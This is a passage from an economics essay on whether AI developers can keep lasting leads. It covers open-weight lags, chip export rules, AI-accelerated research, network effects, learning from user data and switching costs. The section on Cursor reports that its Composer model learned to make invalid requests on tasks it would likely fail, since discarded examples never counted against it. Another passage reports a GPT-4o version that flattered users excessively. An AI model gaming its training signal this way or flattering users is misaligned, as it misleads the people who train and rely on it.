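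A company that already has chips and experienced researchers can produce another model for roughly the cost of the final training run, but a newcomer must also pay for everything the $5.6 million figure leaves out. Cheap training runs are therefore good evidence that established rivals can keep up, but weaker evidence that new ones can enter.

### The measured gap

Most attempts to measure technical leads compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that scores models of different ages on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI,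 with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because an open-weight model's score stays the same after release. A measurement made just after a big open-weight release will therefore show the followers closer to the leader than one made just before.

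Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed, the best open-weight model on this measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 had been out since August, so if Epoch counted back from October, about two months of that gap passed after the model's release.

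Several other groups have made similar comparisons. Epoch AI has also published an average for general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), named the closed models that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 most resembled, and the gap between their release dates and GLM-5.2's gives the lag.

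| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Mozilla | Best available | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
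| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was strongest at cybersecurity, so open-weight models are not always weakest there. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement about how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be closer to what a customer would notice.

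First impressions of a new model are even less reliable. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at multi-step agentic tasks. CAISI tested the model's hacking skills and placed it below Opus 4.8.

All these measures begin at a closed model's public release, but Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders of important software. About five months after announcing it, the company reported that GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated attacks on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

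The gap between open and closed models does not seem to be closing steadily. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI's range for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trends for open and closed models until they met, and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

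### Limits on remote access to chips

American export rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

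Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would widen the average gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. If every model is three months behind at release and releases are six months apart, the gap grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. The models would probably also be worse, since Moonshot would have less computing power for training and experiments.

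Other Chinese companies could fill some of the time between Moonshot's releases with their own, but the rule affects them as well. American open-weight models limit how far the gap can grow more dependably. Amazon does not need a licence to use chips in the United States, and Ergo is six months behind.

Companies may not keep giving such models away. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark in 2026, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. OpenAI has released some open-weight models but keeps its best ones closed. Xu and colleagues model a developer that knows a rival is coming. If keeping its customer would cost too much, the developer publishes everything that might encourage use and charges a high fee to earn what it can before the customer leaves. If the customer is worth keeping, the developer discloses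 less, because openness would also make the rival's model easier to adopt.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The record so far may be a poor guide if AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI. A company with the best model could then use it to build the next one faster than its rivals can, and its lead would grow with each new model. This is the best reason to think a lead of a few months could turn into lasting dominance.

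A follower can fall further behind in ability even if its lag in time stays the same. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research every year and a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly six months later. If those six months now contain six months of progress at today's pace, they will contain 12 months' worth a year from now and 24 a year after that. The follower's model could become a steadily worse substitute for the leader's even though measurements like Raschka's showed no change.

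The lead would grow if the leader kept its best research model to itself. If this let the leader work one and a half times as fast as the follower, a six-month lead would become a 12-month lead after a year, measured in months of the follower's work. Selling the model would bring in revenue now but give away some of this advantage, because rivals could use the model in their own research.

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of its business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading, and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. The warning implies that Anthropic, despite quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, does not expect its current advantages to protect it for long.

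In an amended version in November, Anthropic went further and wrote that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It based this on internal measurements and expectations for its next generation of models, and said that no existing model had reached the threshold. It also admitted that it had once noticed a large acceleration in its own research only after it happened. Anthropic does not plan to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, which would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

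A prospectus's claim that a company is close to self-improving AI is hard to assess. Companies use a prospectus to attract buyers, and such a claim might well do that. They also list every risk they can think of, so that shareholders cannot later complain that nobody warned them. The claim may still be true, but it is a forecast about models that Anthropic has not finished.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good results to more computing and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement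 a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements may describe different things. If progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out, AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without raising the laboratory's pace above its earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely, or describing work that came after the October report. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measured rate of progress.

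Even if automating AI research does speed up progress, it need not produce a single winner. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all automate their research at about the same time, they could leave everyone else behind and still be close to each other. To pull well ahead of the other two, one of them would have to start well before them or have much more computing power to run its automated researchers.

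### What a permanent six-month lead would be worth

Suppose that one company's best model is always six months ahead of every rival's. Competition has driven the price of the older models down to their running cost, $1 a task, and the new model also costs $1 a task to run. The most the leader can charge is

price of the older model + (value of the new model's work − value of the older model's work)

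If the task is to summarise a report and both models do it well, the term in brackets is zero. The leader can charge only $1 and makes no profit on the sale, even if the summary is worth $20 to the customer.

Now suppose the task is to find a fault in a chip design, and a correct answer is worth $1,000. The new model succeeds 60% of the time and the old one 20%, so their answers are worth an average of $600 and $200. If the old model costs $1 to use, the leader can charge up to $401 for the new one. If five customers in a hundred have such problems and the rest want summaries, those five supply all of the company's profit. In six months rivals will be able to do the same job for $1, but by then the leader will have a newer model and customers with harder problems.

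This profit depends on mistakes being hard to spot. If the customer can check answers for free, they can rerun the old model until it gets one right. That takes five attempts on average, which cost $5, while the new model needs 1.67. The customer would therefore pay at most $3 an attempt for the new model, and the leader's margin falls from $400 to $2. This assumes that each attempt is independent, whereas a weak model may make the same mistake every time. A lasting premium is more likely for work such as legal strategy or original research, where a wrong answer can look right for a long time.

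The size of the premium market also depends on how many tasks fall between the two models' abilities. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.1 times as long as its rivals could (2^(6/5.5)). If rivals could manage eight hours of work, only the leader could do tasks of between eight and 17 hours. Mozilla thinks either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours.

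Customers' behaviour gives some support to both sides. According to Mozilla, an open-weight model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had a list price 70% lower than Fable 5's in August 2026. Many businesses bought from Anthropic anyway, and its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and attributes it partly to Anthropic's models slipping relative to OpenAI's. If he is right, customers care about having the best model and quickly notice when another company offers it.

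Cheaper models are a bigger threat in routine work. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to them "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive automation and that closed laboratories will pull ahead in areas where they can train directly on user feedback.

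A leader could avoid the pricing problem by using its best model itself instead of selling access to it. Azhar (2026), in *What Anthropic is really listing*, argues that Anthropic's models could produce scientific discoveries, software and other valuable knowledge, and rejects the view that the company sells "progressively devalued tokens". A drug patent can last much longer than a six-month lead. This is still mostly hypothetical, and Anthropic would also have to compete with companies that already know how to develop drugs.

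A six-month lead over everyone is a generous assumption. The nearest rival limits what the leader can charge, and that rival is usually another closed laboratory. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind. By November 11 Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record. If the nearest rival's model could find the fault in the chip design 55% of the time instead of 20%, the most the leader could charge would fall from $401 to $51.

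## Network effects and learning from user data

A lead of a few months would be worth much more if the leader's popularity made its product better. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. If the leader's product had one, rivals could match its technology and still lose because they would lack its users. Evans credits network effects with making Windows, Google Search, iOS and Instagram almost impossible to displace, whatever their rivals spent. He wrote in February 2026 that no AI company had found an equivalent.

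### Direct and indirect effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the standard account of network effects. A telephone has a direct network effect because every new subscriber is one more person to call. A personal computer has an indirect one because developers write more software for a computer that more people own, and that software attracts more owners.

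The size of a network depends on which products work together. If the customers of two telephone companies can call each other, they all belong to one network, and joining the larger company doesn't let a customer reach more people. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

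In their model, a customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product. Here r is what the product would be worth with no other users, y is the number of users the customer expects it to have, and v(y) is the value of sharing a network with them. If two incompatible products are otherwise identical, both can sell only if

price of A − price of B = v(users of A) − v(users of B)

If customers value a network of 60 million people at $12 a month and one of 20 million at $7, the larger firm can charge $5 more for the same technology as long as it keeps its users. Customers' expectations can also determine which firm becomes larger. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which will make it dominate.

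The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that their colleagues had applied this idea far too freely, and that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the supposed problems. Their objection mostly concerns whether network effects harm society. It matters less for monopoly returns, because a firm that owns a network can charge people for the value they create for each other.

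### When a market tips

A market tips when a small lead grows until one firm has nearly all the customers. Imagine two assistants, A and B, with the same price and the same average quality. Tastes differ, so A's keenest fan would pay T dollars a month more for A than for B, B's keenest fan would pay T dollars more for B, and everyone else is spread evenly between them. A network containing everybody is worth b dollars a month more than an empty one, and its value rises in proportion to its share of users. If A's share is s, its network is worth b × (2s − 1) more than B's. When people choose again, A's share becomes

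new share = 1/2 + (b/T) × (s − 1/2)

Each round of choices multiplies A's lead over an equal split by b/T. If b is $10 and T is $20, a 60% share falls to 55% and then to 52.5%. If b is still $10 but T is $5, a 60% share rises to 70%, then 90%, then 100%. The market tips only if b exceeds T, which means the network matters more to people than their tastes do.

Multi-homing (using several competing providers at once) makes tipping less likely, because someone who uses both assistants adds to both networks. If a fraction m of people multi-home, the market tips only if b × (1 − m) is greater than T. If b is $10 and T is $5, the market doesn't tip when at least half of people multi-home.

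Tipping is also less likely if the benefit flattens as the number of users grows, as Katz and Shapiro assume it eventually does. If a network delivers its full value once it has a fifth of the market, a firm with 60% has no advantage over one with 40%. A newcomer with 2% would still be at a serious disadvantage, so flattening protects established rivals more than new ones.

Social media shows that even strong network effects do not guarantee a single winner. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube exist despite Facebook's enormous user base. MySpace initially had a larger network than Facebook, but it collapsed quickly once people began to leave.

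### Strangers, apps and shared logins

A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else opens an account. The answers stay the same, and they may arrive more slowly if the servers are busy. Katz and Shapiro mention subtler benefits of popularity, such as the ease of finding information about a well-known brand. ChatGPT presumably has these benefits, but they seem too weak to tip the market toward one provider.

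Colleagues who share a workspace benefit from using the same assistant, but they know each other and can agree to switch. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) contrasts the video-calling service Zoom with Craigslist, a very plain website for classified advertisements. Buyers and sellers on Craigslist are strangers, so they can't arrange to leave together. The site took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees and a margin above 90%. No AI assistant has yet become a place that strangers have to use to find each other.

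An indirect network effect, like the one Evans describes for Windows, is more plausible. Developers had to write programs for Windows because nearly everyone used it, and those programs left most people little choice but to buy it. In January 2024 Hagiu thought OpenAI might gain something similar from its new store for customised versions of ChatGPT. By 2026 OpenAI had tried more than one app platform, and Evans suspected it of copying the form of earlier platforms without understanding why they had worked. Software companies that use a model through an API don't create this effect, because their customers rarely know or care which model it is.

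OpenAI's larger ambition is for people to reach other companies' services through ChatGPT. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) might read a recipe on Instagram and order the ingredients from Instacart, a grocery delivery service. New protocols let websites offer their functions to assistants, and people could log in to all of these sites with a ChatGPT account. Evans accepts that this would be a network effect if it worked, and that whoever controlled the standards would have power over everyone else.

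He doubts it will work. Complicated products have exceptions that need their own screens and a human decision. Many companies also have good reason to keep customers on their own sites. Instacart, for example, makes all of its profits from advertisements, which an agent placing an order would presumably skip. And people may not want to use one account for dating, house-hunting and their employer's software.

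Even if the plan works, developers can connect to several assistants. Suppose a shop earns $2 an order and expects 500,000 orders a year through the leading assistant and 50,000 through a smaller one. The smaller one would bring in $100,000 a year. If each connection costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, the shop will connect only to the leader, whose users will then have a better choice of services. If each costs $20,000, the shop will connect to both, and the leader will lose that advantage. Evans expects the cost to be low, since supporting two chatbot standards takes much less code than writing separate iPhone and Android apps, and AI can write the code.

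A leader could respond by making its standard incompatible or by paying developers to avoid rivals, and Katz and Shapiro's result suggests that it would be tempted to. But developers would give up the rivals' customers only if they expected the leader to stay dominant.

Advertising creates a weaker loop, because a larger audience attracts advertisers but few users want more ads. Users benefit only if the company spends the advertising revenue on something they value. Evans thinks OpenAI hopes to use that revenue to offer its more expensive models to people who don't pay, so that they use ChatGPT more. A rival with plenty of money from other sources, such as Google, could do the same without selling many ads in its assistant.

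### Learning from users

Korinek, summarising his work with Vipra in INET's *Neural Network Effects*, accepts that network effects are weaker in AI than in social media but thinks data feedback loops could still tip the market. In such a loop, use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use.

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways a firm can learn from its customers. In across-user learning, the firm pools everyone's data and improves the product for all of them. In within-user learning, it uses each customer's data to improve the product for that customer. Only across-user learning produces a network effect. An assistant's memory of past conversations is within-user learning, and Evans calls it "stickiness, not a network effect". It gives a user a reason to stay but does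 not improve the product for others.

Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning*, a policy article, that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in. When products learn from past users, a new customer can choose whichever is better today without guessing what everyone else will choose, so a better newcomer can win customers one at a time. Hagiu adds that rivals can buy data, use public data or find better algorithms, whereas buying users is much harder.

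Scale helps more when a company is trying to learn from rare events. Suppose an assistant makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 conversations, and its developer needs 1,000 examples to correct it. A company with 500 million conversations a day will have enough in about five hours and one with 50 million in two days, which is a trivial difference. But if the mistake occurs once in 100 million conversations, the larger company needs 200 days and the smaller one needs five and a half years. Search engines face the same problem with unusual queries.

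Evans doubts that OpenAI's extra data is worth much, because 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. This limits what OpenAI can learn about each person more than what it can learn in total. If 800 million people sent one message a day, they would still produce about 290 billion a year. The bigger problem is that a casual question often leaves no sign of whether the answer was good. Hagiu considers naturally strong data loops rare. His examples are Google Search, Google Maps and Spotify, where ordinary use reveals what people wanted. Chatbot providers have to ask people to rate an answer or choose between two.

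### Training without users

Goldstein and Salib think user data hardly matters to AI progress any more. Until late 2024, companies improved models mostly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Success depends on a large supply of good problems and realistic virtual environments to solve them in, which engineers can build without any customers.

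More user data might even do harm. Goldstein and Salib cite a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered people excessively in 2025, which they attribute to too much training on users' preferences. They contrast AI with social media, where they say the value of a network grows exponentially. (The number of possible connections actually grows with the square of the number of users, and few people want to talk to everyone.)

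Their argument is strong against the idea that billions of ordinary chats will secure OpenAI's lead, but weaker against the idea that records of agents at work will. If an agent spends an hour fixing a program and a programmer corrects the result, the record contains a realistic problem, an attempted solution and some evidence of what was wrong with it. Engineers try to put much the same things into an artificial environment.

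Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that human data could matter again for physical work. A model might learn to be an electrician by watching a video feed and directing a person's hands. But they argue that if AI companies have to pay people to take part, any company with enough money can get the same data, so having more customers gives the leader no advantage.

### Evidence from coding tools

In 2024 ICLE, a policy institute sceptical of antitrust intervention, found little evidence for data network effects and few empirical studies of them. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* called fears of monopoly in generative AI overstated. Since then, the most direct evidence that usage data improves models has come from Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. Cursor's usage data is unusually informative because programmers either keep or discard a suggested change.

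In September 2025 Cursor described how it trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on people's responses to its suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a version and collect the data for the next round of training within two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had far fewer bad ones to reject.

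Cursor later used a similar method on Composer, its model for longer tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version every five hours. When they compared versions on real users, the new one showed small gains. Its edits survived in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor still trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, as Goldstein and Salib would expect, but Jackson and colleagues found that users are much harder to simulate than computers.

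Learning from users also took a lot of engineering. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to another program. Because discarded examples never counted against it, Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. A company with ten times as many users would not necessarily be ten times better at finding such problems.

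A larger test came in July 2026 with Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that recorded how developers and agents worked on software. Elon Musk called the model "Opus-class", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So the data may have helped Grok catch up, but it did not put Grok far ahead.

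It is also impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's data. The companies used reinforcement learning in environments created by large groups of AI agents, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and Cursor reported no comparison with a version trained without the usage records. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*) and later renamed the product Grok Build (Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The data's value cannot be inferred from the price either, because SpaceX was also buying a popular product and the team that made it.

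Cursor's experience suggests that the benefits of usage data may go to whoever owns the application. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding for a fraction of the price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This made Cursor a competitor of the laboratories whose models it had been selling. If the same happens in law, accounting and medicine, learning from usage data could produce many specialised leaders instead of one general one.

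Businesses may also refuse to let a supplier learn from their most valuable work. Hagiu notes that companies such as OpenAI already offer customised models that keep a customer's data separate. Such a model can improve for that customer alone, which creates a switching cost but no network effect. In 2026 Cursor staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Customers who worry about this will probably ask for stricter contracts.

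### Models that never stop learning

Evans considers continual learning the most obvious breakthrough that could give AI a true network effect. A model with this ability would keep learning from its work after release, without its developer having to train a new version. Cursor's five-hour cycle roughly approximates this, but each cycle needs billions of tokens of user interactions to make progress, whereas a person can learn from a single correction.

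If an accountant corrects an agent's reading of a tax rule, the agent might remember the correction only for the accountant's firm, which would give the firm a reason to stay with that provider. If the agent applied the correction for every customer, the product would improve for other firms too, and the provider with the most accountants as users would have the best tax agent.

The resulting advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose every doubling of an agent's experience cuts its errors by a fifth. A leader with eight times its rival's experience is three doublings ahead, so it makes about half as many errors (0.8³ = 0.51). When the rival gets 10% of tasks wrong, the leader gets 5.1% wrong, and many customers will pay for the difference. If both firms keep learning until the rival's error rate is 1% and the leader's is 0.51%, the gap shrinks from 4.9 percentage points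 to 0.49. The lead is then worth less for routine work, but it would remain valuable where a single mistake is very expensive, or if customers kept giving the agents harder work.

Continual learning would also make customers' expectations more important. In the 2020 version of their paper, Hagiu and Wright stress that such products can improve while people are still using them. A business signing a three-year contract would therefore care which agent would learn fastest during the contract, and might choose the one it expected to be most popular. Such expectations could be self-fulfilling, as in Katz and Shapiro's model.

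Rivals would have a strong incentive to stop a leader from getting that far. When use produces valuable data, firms have reason to sell below cost to get more of it, so competition for the data could consume much of the eventual profit in advance. In Hagiu and Wright's model, if the leader gets far enough ahead, the challenger stops subsidising its customers and the leader can raise its price. Korinek suggests making companies share training data to prevent this kind of concentration. But Hagiu warns that sharing can also hurt customers, because firms have less reason to cut prices to gain data that their rivals will also receive.

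## Switching costs and the use of several providers

A provider that has neither the best model nor the most users can still keep its customers if switching costs are high enough. These costs are what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing provider. The Oxford economist Paul Klemperer, who worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, traces them in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) to any investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with another, such as learning a program's commands. Some companies create switching costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer schemes.

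### A bargain first, a higher price later

Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month to provide, including the cost of capital, and several companies offer equally good ones. To change provider, a customer has to move files, reconnect accounts and explain their preferences again, which they would pay $60 to avoid. Once they have settled in, their provider can charge them up to $60 more in total than a rival would before switching becomes worthwhile. If the customer will need the service for another 12 months, the price can rise by $5 a month, to $25.

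Providers know that a settled customer is worth an extra $60, so they compete to sign up new ones. One might offer the first three months free, which costs it $60. The customer then pays nothing for three months and $25 a month for the next 12, or $300 in all, the same as 15 months at $20 (ignoring interest). The provider has market power for a year but earns no more than its cost of capital over the whole period.

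The bargains firms offer to attract customers fully offset the later gains from locking them in only in the simplest models. Klemperer argues that switching costs usually raise firms' profits, partly because each firm concentrates on its own customers and does little to win its rivals'. Low prices are also less tempting to customers who expect them to rise later, so firms have less reason to cut prices. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) shows that prices can be higher even in the early period than they would be if switching were free. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) shows that firms acting independently may charge locked-in customers as much as a cartel would. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) finds higher prices and profits in a market that never ends, where new customers keep arriving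 and some old ones leave.

Other theorists have found exceptions. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* argues that switching costs can make markets more competitive when firms have to charge everyone the same price. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, accept that switching costs could raise or lower average prices, depending on what customers expect, but think an increase more likely. When Klemperer reviewed the evidence in 2005, it was thin and came mostly from laboratory experiments, which suggested that switching costs raise profits.

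Charging everyone a single price also makes large market shares shrink and small ones grow, the opposite of a network effect. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. Suppose a large provider has ten million settled subscribers, a small one has one million, and two million newcomers will choose whichever is cheaper this year. Each newcomer will be worth $60 once settled, or $120 million in total. By charging $25 a month instead of $20 for a year, the large provider collects an extra $600 million from its existing subscribers, far more than the newcomers are worth. The small provider would collect only $60 million from the same increase, so it keeps its price at $20 and signs up the newcomers.

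A firm that signs up customers before it has serious rivals may not have to give away the gain from switching costs in advance. OpenAI was arguably in that position in 2023. But the gain from a $60 switching cost is small for this industry. Evans estimates that ChatGPT has 800–900 million users and that 5% of them pay, which is at most about 45 million people. At $60 each, OpenAI could collect $2.7 billion once, a quarter of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. To earn $10 billion of economic profit every year, it would have to charge each paying user about $18.50 a month above cost, and few people would pay nearly double to avoid spending an afternoon switching providers.

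### Consumers

Most people use only one assistant. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of American chatbot-app users regularly used one app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month, and its figures leave out people who use a second assistant in a web browser. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) found much the same a few months earlier. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider, and only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Cursor. The Moores work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, and took their subscription data from the research firm Yipit.

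People who use only one assistant may still be able to leave it easily. Apptopia suggests that most people have no use for a second because the products are so similar and companies copy each other's improvements so quickly. If that is right, people stay because they would gain little by switching, and a price rise of a few dollars could make them leave.

Apptopia also compared how much time people spent in their usual assistant, on days when they used it, in the 30 days before and the 30 days after they downloaded another. In three of the four combinations it studied, people kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. People mostly seem to keep using their usual assistant after trying another, though those who download a second chatbot may be in a period when they need AI more.

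Most subscribers also stay for at least a year. Moore and Moore report that 68% of ChatGPT's paying users remained after 12 months, compared with 57% of Gemini's. If the same proportion left each month, ChatGPT would lose about 3.2% of its subscribers a month and Gemini 4.6%, so the average subscriber would stay for about 32 months with ChatGPT and 22 with Gemini. Spread over 32 months, the $60 in the example would support a price rise of less than $2 a month. The gap was wider among all desktop users, with 50% of ChatGPT's and 25% of Gemini's remaining after a year. These figures don't show whether people stay because they like the product or because leaving is too much trouble.

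An assistant's memory of past conversations ought to be the most important switching cost, because it grows with use. Evans doubts that it matters to most people yet, since they use ChatGPT too little to benefit from it. Memory is also unusually easy to move. A user can ask one assistant to list everything it has stored about them, then give the list to another. Anthropic released a feature for importing memories into Claude around the end of February 2026. A long archive of conversations is harder to transfer in a useful form, and the user has to reauthorise connections to email, calendars and work files.

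The law only partly helps users switch providers. Since 2018, European data-protection law has let people obtain the personal data they gave a company in a form that another company's software can read. Regulators have interpreted this right as excluding conclusions the company drew itself, so it may not cover an assistant's private notes on what its user likes.

Preinstalled assistants discourage switching in a different way, because people who never chose a provider are unlikely to think about leaving it. This favours Google and Apple, which control what comes installed on a phone, more than OpenAI.

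### The ChatGPT uninstalls of February 2026

Consumers' loyalty to AI providers faced an unusual test at the end of February 2026. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, with similar limits.

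On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, an increase of 295%. Lee (2026) reports this estimate from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Over the first four days, daily uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and on March 2 its daily US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

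The effect on the number of ChatGPT users was much smaller. Daily American users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Lee estimates that they were only 2% below the previous week, and worldwide use rose on the Monday. A fourfold increase in uninstalls can involve very few people if hardly anyone normally deletes the app. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or erase an account, so some of those who left in anger could quickly return.

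Even a small loss for ChatGPT could be a large gain for a competitor. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if one in a hundred ChatGPT users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. It is unclear how much of Claude's rise came from the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a March brief, attributes it largely to a better product and advertising, and notes that Claude had been climbing since late January. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements alone raised its daily users by 11%, according to eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

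Apptopia found that Claude's churn, the proportion of users who stop using an app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. ChatGPT's was still the lowest of any chatbot, at 25%. Sensor Tower later concluded, according to The American Bazaar, that people were increasingly willing to change assistants, often because of a particular event.

The episode shows that people who want to leave ChatGPT can do so almost at once. It is weaker evidence about how many would leave over a $5 price increase, since the motive here was anger at a military contract.

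### Developers

A company that builds software on one model can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code, because the main providers' APIs work in similar ways. Routing services make switching even easier. OpenRouter, the largest, gives developers one interface to hundreds of models and can send a request to a second model if the first is unavailable. Developers pay a 5.5% fee for this service when they buy credit.

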